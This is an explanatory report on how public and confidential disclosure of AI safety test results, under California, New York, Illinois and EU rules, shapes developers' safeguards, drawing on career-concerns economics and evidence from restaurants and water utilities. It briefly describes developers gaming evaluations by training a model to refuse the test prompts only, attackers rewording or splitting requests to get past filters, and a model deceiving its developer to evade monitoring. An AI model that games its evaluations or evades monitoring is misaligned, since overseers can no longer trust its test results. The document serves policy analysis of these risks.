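# How disclosing AI safety evaluation results affects the safeguards developers put in place

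## What do AI developers disclose about safety tests, and to whom?

The companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release. They publish some of the results, usually in a long document on the day of release, and send some to government offices in confidence. For several years, developers chose whether and how to disclose results. Since the start of 2026, a California law has required some of this disclosure. European officials gained the power to enforce similar rules in August, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

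Supporters of these rules hope that developers will protect their models better if outsiders can see their test results. Developers may do so, or they may mostly produce better-looking results. There is still little direct evidence about AI developers, so much of the argument has to rely on economists' models of how people behave when they know others are watching, and on the record of older industries.

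A *safety evaluation* tests what harm a model could do, or how well the measures against that harm work. These measures are called *safeguards*. They include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering out such requests or the answers to them, limiting who gets access, monitoring how people use the model, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. *Safeguard implementation* means that the safeguards are in place and work in use. A developer has implemented little if it announces a filter but never switches it on, or if the filter does well in the company's own test but a user can get past it in an afternoon.

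*Disclosure* means giving evaluation results to the public, or to a regulator in confidence. An *observer* is anyone who sees the results and can reward or penalise the developer for them. Observers include regulators, customers, investors, employees and rival companies.

### One result, from test to regulator

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its newly trained model could help someone make a biological weapon. Staff write 100 requests of the kind such a person might send, and biologists grade the answers. At this stage the model has no refusal training and no filter, and it gives useful help on 60 of the 100 requests.

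The developer then checks its *safety framework*, the standing document that sets out which test results require which safeguards. Here, a result above 40 means the developer may not release the model without refusal training, a filter on biology questions and tighter security for the weights. The developer adds all three and runs the 100 requests again. This time, 3 of them get useful help. A committee of senior staff reviews both results, judges the safeguards adequate and approves the release.

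On release day the company publishes a *system card* (or model card), a report anyone can read on the model's tests and safeguards. The company may cover biology in one paragraph, reporting that the model crossed the threshold, that the company applied the safeguards in its framework, and that with those in place the model helped with 3 of 100 requests. In California, a system card with the required contents also meets the company's legal duty to publish a report on each new model.

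Employees often use a model inside the company before its public release, sometimes with fewer safeguards. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of the catastrophic risk from internal use, so the office may learn more. Whether the summary includes the figure of 60 depends on how the company assessed that risk and how much it left out.

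The developer makes almost every decision in this process. It writes the requests, sets the threshold, judges whether the safeguards are good enough and drafts the card.

### Results before and after safeguards

The 60 is a *pre-mitigation* result, meaning that testers evaluated the model before safeguards were added. The 3 is a *post-mitigation* result. System cards do not always include both, and a low post-mitigation score is hard to interpret on its own.

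A little arithmetic shows why. Let *c* be the share of requests on which the unprotected model could give useful help, *s* the share of that help which the safeguards block, and *e* the share of the remaining help that the testers manage to bring out. The score they record is then *c* × (1 − *s*) × *e*. A determined user, who keeps trying for longer than the testers did, can get *c* × (1 − *s*). Quite different values give the same score:

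| Explanation | Model could help (*c*) | Safeguards block (*s*) | Testers bring out (*e*) | Recorded score | Help a determined user gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 3% | 0% | 100% | 3% | 3% |
| Strong safeguard | 60% | 95% | 100% | 3% | 3% |
| Weak test | 60% | 50% | 10% | 3% | 30% |

In the weak test, testers try each request only once, whereas a real attacker would reword it or split it into harmless-looking pieces.

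Two models may each help with 3 in 100 harmful requests when their safeguards are in place, one because it isn't capable of helping with more and the other because its safeguards block most requests. If someone steals the weights and removes the refusal training, the first model still helps with 3 in 100, but the second helps with 60. An observer who has the pre-mitigation figure, measured without safeguards, can see how much the model's safety depends on them, but not whether they were tested well. A developer could report 60 before and 3 after because its filter is strong or because its testers made little effort to get past it. To tell which, an observer needs to know how hard the testers tried or have someone else repeat the test. A weak pre-mitigation test can also make a capable model look harmless.

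### What developers must publish, and what goes to officials in confidence

California was the first US state with a law of this kind. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law covers "frontier" developers, which train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

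*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's unofficial archive copy of the statute, sets out steps much like those in the biology example. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards when a model's results call for them, and reviews whether those safeguards are adequate before it deploys the model or uses it extensively in-house. By the time it deploys a new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Under the statute, a risk is catastrophic if it could lead to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as help with biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control.

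The statute sets no threshold or minimum safeguard of its own. It requires companies to summarise results but doesn't separate those from before and after mitigation, so a company could arguably comply by reporting only one kind. The statute does make a company's own framework binding. A large developer can face a penalty for breaking its framework. It can also face one for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company can change its framework if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It may also redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

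*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, describes the law's logic as trusting the companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, while giving government the power to verify their claims. The statute's text provides more clearly for trust than for verification. No provision requires a developer to let an outsider repeat its tests.

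Developers disclose different information confidentially. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours. Under the narrow definition of such incidents, theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. All these reports are exempt from California's public-records law. From 2027, the public will get an annual summary of incidents, anonymised and aggregated.

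New York's law is close to California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and large developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each item in the framework. Large developers must also file a statement of their ownership and contacts before they may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the confidential reports and may add publication requirements by regulation, a power that California's Office of Emergency Services lacks under SB 53. The New York office has already opened registration, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General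 Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A new unit under the attorney general will lead enforcement, according to PYMNTS's *New York Creates AI Enforcement Unit as States Step Up Oversight* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will go further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. A developer may not tie the auditor's fee to the findings, and must give the auditor unredacted versions of what it published. It then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The auditor checks whether the developer meets the Act's requirements, which largely means checking it against standards the developer wrote itself, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) also points out. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties do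 not begin until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm thinks the three state laws together amount to a de facto national standard, because developers offer their most advanced models nationwide.

The European Union relies more on confidential disclosure. Its AI Act applies to companies that have used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI, grants a waiver. California's threshold is ten times higher. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for employees of AI companies, explains that a company can comply by following a Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show in other ways that it complies. The Commission expected signatories to follow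 the Code from August 2025, and its enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026.

Under the Code, a signatory gives the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market. It must publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The Code also covers the quality of the tests in more detail than the state laws do. Evaluators should have adequate staff and computing power, and the recommended minimum time with the model is twenty business days. Where appropriate and secure, they should also get a version with minimal safeguards, which they need for a pre-mitigation result. Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. They must report the theft of a model's weights within five days, even if no one is hurt.

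| Law | Recipient | Content | Timing | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Public | Framework; summary of each model's risk assessments and results | Framework reviewed yearly; summary by deployment | $1m per violation |
| | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Internal-use risk summaries; critical incidents | Every 3 months; 15 days | Same |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Public | As in California, with a more detailed framework | As in California | $1m, then $3m per later violation |
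| | Department of Financial Services, in confidence | As in California | Every 3 months; 72 hours | Same |
| Illinois (from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | Public | As in California, plus redacted audit report | As in California; audit report within 30 days of receipt | $1m, then $3m per later violation |
| | Emergency Management Agency, in confidence (incidents also to the attorney general) | As in California | Every 3 months; 72 hours | Same |
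| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (enforceable) | AI Office, in confidence | Model report; serious incidents | Before market release; 2 to 15 days by type of harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| | Public | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | No fixed date | Same |

A $1 million fine in the United States is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer that counts as large. If disclosure changes what these companies do, it will probably be because they also face pressure from other observers or fear what a lawsuit would reveal.

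### Tests by government institutes, and the federal position

Governments also test models themselves, by agreement with the developers. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this testing. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a NIST announcement of 5 May 2026, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies that give CAISI access to models before release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so federal testers can obtain their own equivalent of the 60 in the biology example, whatever the system card later contains. The announcement does not include any evaluation results.

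Britain's AI Security Institute also works with developers voluntarily. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute, jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published reports on both.

US federal law has no comparable duty to disclose. A 2026 executive order set up a 30-day window in which companies can show their most cyber-capable models to national security agencies before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the arrangement is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch. The White House finished the accompanying framework for testing hacking abilities by its deadline of 1 August, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen them or when companies would start to use it, Constantin (2026) reported in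 *The White House says its AI framework is done*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later found that the framework was still unpublished, so neither the test rules nor the results are public.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft Senate bill in September that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government stop the release of an unsafe model. The bill would also override state AI laws, so the state duties in the table may not last.

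### Four ways to respond

Suppose the developer in the biology example knows, before it starts work on the safeguards, that outsiders will see its results. It might spend another month improving the filter, until patient and well-paid testers can no longer get around it. Lawmakers want developers to respond this way, by building better safeguards.

A developer might also install a filter because every rival has one and going without would look reckless, even though its own engineers have reason to think that closely monitoring accounts would stop more misuse.

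The team might also improve only the score, by training the model to refuse the 100 test requests and others with similar wording. The score can then fall from 3 to 1 while the model still answers a differently worded request. Improving a disclosed result without a matching gain in safety is called *gaming*.

Finally, the company might test less or report selectively. It could skip testing the unprotected model and never produce the 60, or run the test and leave the number out of the card. A large company may well do several of these at once, with one team improving the filter while another decides which figures to publish.

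## Why would being observed make a developer work harder on safeguards?

Nobody pays the developer in the biology example for lowering its score from 60 to 3. If it works harder because outsiders will see the score, it must expect their opinion of it to help or hurt it later. For instance, hospitals might trust it with more sensitive work, or good researchers might turn down its job offers. Economists call this motive *career concerns* because they first studied it in managers who wanted to seem capable to future employers.

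In 1980 the economist Eugene Fama argued that managers would work hard even without bonuses, because the labour market would notice how well they did. Holmstrom (1999) modelled this argument in *Managerial Incentive Problems* and found that it holds only under narrow assumptions. He wrote about employees, so applying his findings to AI developers is an analogy.

### The model, step by step

A developer's safety competence is its skill at making models safe, apart from how hard it works on any one of them. Suppose nobody, including the developer, knows exactly how competent it is, and everyone starts from the same estimate.

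The developer chooses how much effort to put into the safeguards on its current model. Observers can't see the effort, only a test result, which is a simple sum:

result = ability + effort + noise

A higher result means a safer model, so in the biology example the result rises as the number of harmful answers falls. The noise is luck and measurement error, such as which 100 requests the staff happened to write.

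In the second period, observers reward the developer according to their new estimate of its ability. The game then ends, so the developer has no reason to make an effort in that period, and only its first-period choice matters.

How far a single result moves the estimate depends on *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance. High precision means little uncertainty. Let *h* be the precision of what observers believed beforehand (the prior), and *p* the precision of the result as a signal of ability. Holmstrom assumes that ability and noise both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. Observers work out how much effort to expect, subtract it from the result, and treat what is left as evidence of ability. Their new estimate is a weighted average:

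new estimate = [*h* × old estimate + *p* × (result − expected effort)] / (*h* + *p*)

Now suppose the developer makes one unit more effort than observers expect. The result goes up by 1, they subtract the same amount as before, and their estimate goes up by *p* / (*h* + *p*). The reward comes later, so the developer multiplies it by a discount factor, the value today of a reward of 1 in the next period. It keeps adding effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in:

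marginal cost of effort = discount factor × *p* / (*h* + *p*)

With more than two periods, the right-hand side becomes a sum over all later rewards, and Holmstrom made some mistakes in writing it out. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, found that one equation started the sum a period too early, as if effort could raise pay the manager had already received. Heinsalu also repaired a proof and stated what the model must assume about the cost of effort. The corrections left the results qualitatively the same, and the two-period condition above is consistent with the corrected version.

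For a worked example, let effort *a* cost *a*²/2. The marginal cost is then simply *a*, so effort equals the right-hand side of the condition. With a discount factor of 0.9:

| Developer and test | Prior precision (*h*) | Signal precision (*p*) | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little-known developer, rough test | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Little-known developer, better test | 1 | 3 | 0.675 |
| Well-known developer, rough test | 9 | 1 | 0.09 |

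Full effort would be 1, the point at which the last unit of effort costs exactly what it adds to the result. Concern for reputation produces less effort than that in all three cases. The better test raises effort by half. The well-known developer makes little effort because observers already have a firm opinion of it, which one more result won't change much.

### Why effort rises although nobody is fooled

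Observers who expect an effort of 0.45 subtract 0.45 from the result, so the work doesn't improve their opinion of the developer. It may seem odd that the developer still makes the effort.

Suppose the developer stops making this effort. Its result comes out 0.45 lower, but observers don't know why and still subtract 0.45 for effort. Their estimate of its ability drops by half of that, 0.225, which is a loss of about 0.20 to the developer in today's terms, while the effort it saved is worth only about 0.10. *Assessing Managerial Ability* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2017), a survey of this research, compares the manager to Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who has to run as fast as possible just to stay still.

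Observers also could not keep expecting no effort. An extra unit of work earns the developer the same reward whatever observers expect, so the developer would still raise its effort to 0.45, and observers would learn to expect that level.

This last step depends on ability and effort contributing separately to the result. They may instead multiply, since a skilled safety team probably gets more out of an extra month than a weak one. If observers expect no effort, they learn nothing about skill from the result and ignore it, so the developer has no reason to try. If they expect a lot of effort, they learn a lot from the result, so the developer has a strong reason to work hard. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, note that such cases can have several stable outcomes. *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* (2025) deals with the same difficulty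 for workers who also have a bonus contract. Two industries with identical disclosure rules could therefore end up with very different safeguards, depending on what observers expect.

Averaged over good and bad luck, observers' estimate of the developer is the same after the result as before it. If the developer's current income is fixed, voluntary disclosure therefore makes it work harder for no gain on average. Before the test exists, the developer would prefer a vague one. Yildirim (2026), in *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns*, finds something similar among employees whom an employer rates side by side. Their expected pay is the same under every rating system, so they prefer the kind that leads them to work less.

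### What has to be true for reputation to work

Being observed gives a developer little reason to work harder on safeguards if observers are unlikely to understand the result. A reader who can't tell whether a score of 3 in 100 reflects a strong safeguard or a weak test learns little about the developer's competence.

More information doesn't always increase effort. Dewatripont and colleagues show that, under fairly ordinary assumptions, extra information about the noise raises effort, while extra information about ability alone lowers it. By that logic, a system card would strengthen the incentive if it included the number of hours testers spent trying to get past the filter. A page on the safety team's credentials would weaken it, because readers would then rely less on the result. If the credentials doubled the prior precision from 1 to 2 in the worked example, effort would fall from 0.45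 to 0.30.

Developers usually write their own tests, which is a problem because they can influence how much the results reveal. Hermalin and Weisbach describe cautious managers who pick the riskiest project available because its outcome reveals the least about their ability. A developer worried about its reputation could choose a noisy test for the same reason.

Observers also have to care about safety and be able to act on it. In Holmstrom's model, employers compete for the manager until pay matches estimated ability. AI developers aren't rewarded as directly. If a developer gains only a tenth as much from each unit of estimated competence, effort in the first row of the table drops from 0.45 to 0.045. A customer who wants a good coding tool may not care how well the model refuses questions about pathogens. A regulator may care but have little power. Under SB 53, for example, California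 can't penalise a developer for weak results that the developer reports honestly.

Full effort (an effort of 1) is based only on what the result is worth to those who reward the developer. Most of the people a misused model might kill are neither the developer's customers nor its shareholders, so full effort could still be far too low for society.

Being observed makes a developer work harder only while its reputation is still unsettled. Hermalin and Weisbach model a ten-period career using the same numbers as the first row. At the start, the marginal return to effort is about 1.35, so a newcomer works harder than is efficient to build a reputation. The return then falls every period, partly because observers know more and partly because less time remains to benefit, reaching zero in the last period.

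Frontier developers may escape some of this decline, because an old reputation goes out of date. Staff leave, and a new generation of models may need safeguards that nobody has built before. Holmstrom also analyses ability that drifts at random, so observers never finish learning about it. Effort then settles at a constant level, whereas without drift it eventually falls to zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, that constant level is about 0.85 if the drift in each period has the same variance as the noise, and about 0.46 if it has a hundredth of that variance. It isn't clear how fast safety competence drifts at a company like OpenAI or Google, or whether customers revise their opinion with each system card.

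The developer must also value the future. Lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.3 cuts effort in the first row from 0.45 to 0.15. A company might discount that steeply if it is about to run out of money, or if its leaders think the next year of AI progress will decide which companies survive.

Evidence from other industries indirectly supports parts of this. Hermalin and Weisbach consider a direct test impossible because nobody can measure effort. But researchers can measure whether rewards follow perceived ability, and they have found that this happens in fund management. When a hedge fund does well, investors put in more money, and the manager earns fees on it. In one study Hermalin and Weisbach review, those future fees were worth about three times the manager's direct reward for the same performance. The ratio was 5.5 for brand-new funds and 3.3 for three-year-old funds, as one would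 expect if investors learn most from early results. In private equity, the future fees were worth 63% of the direct reward. These figures show that reputation can be worth a lot of money where customers watch returns closely and can move their savings. They don't show that managers worked harder because of it, and buyers of AI services have no measure of safety as simple as a fund's returns.

### When less detail draws out more effort

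In the worked example, a sharper test always produces more effort. Dewatripont and colleagues give a case in which the opposite happens.

A student has a talent of 0, 1 or 5, each equally likely, and doesn't know which. Hard work adds 1 to the grade, but the student dislikes it as much as losing between 1/3 and 2/3 in pay. Employers pay an amount equal to their estimate of the student's talent. If the school publishes exact grades, hard work raises pay only for a student with talent 0, whom employers mistake for one with talent 1. The student therefore has a one-third chance of gaining 1, which isn't enough to make up for the effort, and doesn't work hard.

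Now suppose the school publishes only "pass" or "fail", with a pass for any grade of 1 or more. If employers expect hard work, they expect everyone to pass, so they pay 2, the average talent, for a pass. A student who takes it easy has a one-in-three chance of failing and being paid nothing, so their expected pay is only 4/3. Hard work now raises expected pay by 2/3, which is enough to outweigh the effort. Pass/fail reporting encourages hard work because a mediocre student who passes is grouped with brilliant ones.

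A safety framework with thresholds could have the same effect. A developer might work harder to meet the required standard if it publishes only whether its safeguards met it, rather than an exact score, and if meeting it puts the company in the same class as the best in the industry. But this only works on a developer that expects to score near the threshold, because one that is sure to pass or sure to fail has no reason to do more.

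The result also depends on the unusually large gap between talents of 1 and 5. Dewatripont and colleagues prove that exact grades do better than pass or fail when ability and noise are both *log-concave*. The bell curve meets this technical condition, which rules out separate clumps and very long tails. The case for coarse reporting therefore depends on developers falling into distinct classes of competence. With so few companies at the frontier, it is hard to say whether they do.

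In another example, publishing a result reduces effort. A worker runs a machine, and outsiders see only how worn it is afterwards. Hard work wears it out faster, so the worker slows down to look careful. Safety testing can work the same way, because a team that searches harder for dangerous abilities finds more of them, which makes its model look worse.

### A company has staff, owners and rivals

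Holmstrom's model describes a single manager's reputation, so it may fit a developer's individual safety staff better than the company, which employs thousands of people. A system card shows the safety staff's work to other laboratories that might hire them. In *The economics of career concerns, part II*, a companion paper on government agencies, officials who specialise have stronger incentives than those who handle many kinds of task. This suggests that a dedicated safety team would respond more to publication than engineers who also build the product.

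However, staff may disagree about what to publish, since a bad result can embarrass the people who built the filter and vindicate those who warned about it. *Disclosure and Incentives in Teams* (Onuchic and Ramos, 2023) models a team that decides whether to reveal its joint result. The team often reveals only some results, which can give individual members more reason to contribute, depending on whether one member can decide alone or the group has to agree.

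An owner may also care what outsiders think a company is worth because they might have to sell shares early. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2025) study such an insider in *Motivational and informational financial ratings*. In their model, investors who buy a rating to trade on it want to know what type of company it is. They don't pay to learn about the insider's effort, because they can already predict it. A rating designed for them therefore does little to encourage effort, while one that combines information about type and effort does more. Chaigneau and Sahuguet give the example of a rating that shows how exposed a company is to climate risk without giving its managers any reason to reduce the harm they do. A safety rating that told shareholders which AI developer was likeliest to face lawsuits could have the same weakness.

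In its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a risk, along with "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). So the company treats reputation as affecting its value. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' interests against responsible development (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*). The founders will also keep control through a special class of shares, according to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so outside shareholders who dislike a poor safety result could sell but would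 find it hard to replace the management.

Owners who plan to sell soon can also give a developer the wrong incentives. Hermalin and Weisbach explain a model by the economist Jeremy Stein in which a company makes its current figures look better in ways that harm its future. It does this more when its owners are more likely to sell early, and also when the figures are more precise, because the market then reacts to them more strongly. Similarly, a developer can improve its reputation with anything that raises its evaluation results, whether or not it makes the safeguards better.

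Having rivals can weaken this incentive, because observers use each company's results to judge the others. Developers hire from the same pool and use similar methods, so a good result at one suggests that the others are competent too. Yildirim calls the consequence reputational free-riding, in which each agent's own result counts for less, so each works less. If two developers have the numbers in the first row of the table and their abilities have a correlation of 0.8, effort falls from 0.45 to about 0.36 when observers use both results to judge each company.

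Comparing developers helps when their results share noise, for example because one institute tests both models with the same set of questions. If the questions happen to be easy, both results go up, and observers can correct for that. When the developers' abilities are unrelated and the noise has a correlation of 0.8, effort rises to about 0.54. This is an argument for common tests, which the state laws don't require.

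The main problem with the analogy is that observers also reward AI developers for capability, and usually reward it more than safety. The companion paper on government agencies finds that having several missions weakens an agency's incentives, especially when outsiders aren't sure which mission it is pursuing. An AI developer is a fairly extreme case because it promises safety while selling capability, and nobody outside can see how it divides its staff and computing power between them. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it builds AI that can improve itself, and that it won't slow down on its own. A company in that position could sincerely care about its reputation for safety and still assign its best engineers to the next model.

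## Did publishing safety results make other industries safer?

Since the late 1990s, American restaurants, water utilities, mine owners and employers have faced rules that brought their safety results to more people. Economists have studied whether these rules improved safety, usually by comparing changes in two groups. If violations fall by 10 at businesses whose results become public and by 4 at similar businesses whose results don't, the estimated effect of publication is a fall of 6. The estimate is sound only if violations would have changed by the same amount in both groups without publication, which is often hard to establish.

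### Restaurants, where customers can go elsewhere

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to put hygiene grades in restaurant windows, and inspectors began issuing the cards in January 1998. Inspectors had already been scoring restaurants for years, starting at 100 and taking off, for example, 5 points for food at the wrong temperature or 3 for signs of cockroaches. Now a score of 90 or more earned an A, one in the 80s a B and one in the 70s a C.

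Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998 and found that compulsory grade cards raised inspection scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%. This estimate rests mainly on scores before and after the change, because every restaurant in the county got a card at its next inspection and there was no ungraded group to compare. In cities that at first left display of the cards optional, scores rose by 3.9%, perhaps because owners expected the cards to become compulsory.

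Customers reacted to the cards. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't change when its hygiene score did. With compulsory cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A (nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant) and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C.

The cards seem to have led to some real repairs but also some generous marking, so a higher score didn't necessarily mean a cleaner kitchen. After the cards were introduced, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A. Jin and Leslie think inspectors were ignoring a violation when a restaurant would otherwise have just missed an A. But violations involving the building itself, such as poor ventilation or broken lavatories, also fell by about 19%. An inspector can't easily ignore these, because the next inspector would notice them.

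Jin and Leslie's best-known finding was that compulsory restaurant grade cards cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and food-borne illness with other digestive disorders. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades. Officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the policy debates the paper identified.

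Ho and colleagues began to doubt the finding while planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades around Seattle. They had meant to measure hospital admissions, but the numbers varied so much by chance that even a 20% fall would have been hard to detect. So they re-examined the Los Angeles case using hospital data from 1983 to 2009, whereas Jin and Leslie had used five years of data.

The longer record shows a large salmonella outbreak across Southern California that peaked around 1994 and appears to have been caused mainly by contamination at a single egg ranch. Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, so they covered only the decline, part of which coincided with the introduction of the new cards. In Orange County, which didn't grade its restaurants, reported salmonella fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues applied the original model to the other southern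 counties, none of which had changed its grading rules in those years, they found about the same "effect" as in Los Angeles.

The reanalysis also found a statistical mistake in the original model, which assumed that food-borne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other rising. Correcting this shrinks the estimated effect by more than a third when Los Angeles is compared with the rest of California, and eliminates it when the comparison is with Southern California.

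Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, maintained that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accepted that Los Angeles did not differ significantly from the rest of southern California, and suggested that its grade cards might have improved hygiene across the region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, think this unlikely. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and few people cross it to eat out. Inspectors also needed months to grade more than 20,000 restaurants, so any benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread slowly, but admissions fell across the region at once.

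Handan-Nader and Ho have the stronger case, so it is not safe to conclude that the cards prevented illness. The findings on scores, repairs and revenue still stand, since the critics didn't re-examine them.

Grades can also be too unreliable to reward the right restaurants. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and concluded that New York's inspectors differed too much from one another for its grades to be reliable. In the reputation model, this noise weakens restaurants' incentive to make an effort.

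How results are shown to customers also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of San Francisco restaurants on the review site Yelp, found that posting hygiene scores on the site cut purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to other restaurants. A warning message on the worst restaurants' pages cut them by a further 9%. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to receive another.

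### Water utilities, where customers are stuck

A household that dislikes its water report can't choose another supplier. If disclosure worked only when customers could leave, publishing water violations should have had very little effect.

A 1996 law requires every American community water system to report its water quality to customers each year, including any violations of drinking-water standards. The first reports covered 1998. Systems that serve up to 500 people need only provide a report on request. Larger ones must publish it, for instance in a local newspaper, and those with at least 10,000 customers must mail it to them. Economists can use these cut-offs to compare similar systems that face different disclosure rules.

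Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Utilities that had to mail their reports reduced total violations by 30% to 44%. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, studied 46,900 systems across the country from 1990 to 2001. They looked only at health-based violations, such as excess contaminants, and estimated that disclosure reduced these by about 33%. The improvement lasted at least four years. Mailing the report or posting it online may have helped a little more than publishing it in a newspaper, but the evidence is weaker.

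The raw changes are smaller than a 33% improvement suggests. After 1998, systems serving more than 500 people averaged 0.023 fewer violations a year, while the matched smaller systems averaged about 0.016 more. About two-fifths of the 0.039 difference between these changes therefore comes from the smaller systems getting worse. Publication may have prevented a similar increase in the larger systems, but this assumes that violations in both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Baker and colleagues tested whether the trends matched before 1998, and the results support the comparison.

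It isn't obvious why the utilities improved. They already knew about their violations, having reported them to regulators for years. Customers could switch to bottled water, but Baker and colleagues estimate that drinking accounts for only about 3% of household water use, so the utilities had little revenue to lose. Pressure from voters might have produced a bigger response in richer, better-educated or more Democratic areas, but the response was no bigger there. Baker and colleagues think the utilities most likely learned to run their systems better, though they have no data on what staff did differently. Some managers may also have worried about their own reputations, which would fit the career-concerns model even though the utilities had no customers to win.

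The main weakness of these studies is that utilities monitor their own water. Earlier research found that some had sampled strategically to avoid detecting a violation. Baker and colleagues couldn't check for this nationally, because the detailed records are on paper and their data show only violations, not contamination levels. They therefore couldn't tell whether a utility had become better at cleaning its water or at choosing when to sample. A government audit also found that states correctly reported only about 76% of health-based violations to the federal Environmental Protection Agency.

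Baker and colleagues could test for one kind of gaming. Adding more disinfectant to drinking water kills microbes, which make people ill quickly, but it also creates chemicals that may cause cancer years later. A utility worried about its image might therefore reduce the microbes and accept more of the chemicals. The researchers found no evidence that utilities had done this.

### Mines and workplaces, where investors and workers react

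The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law on financial regulation, requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in their financial reports. Anyone could already look up these records elsewhere. If the law made mines safer, it did so by bringing the same information to people who hadn't been looking for it.

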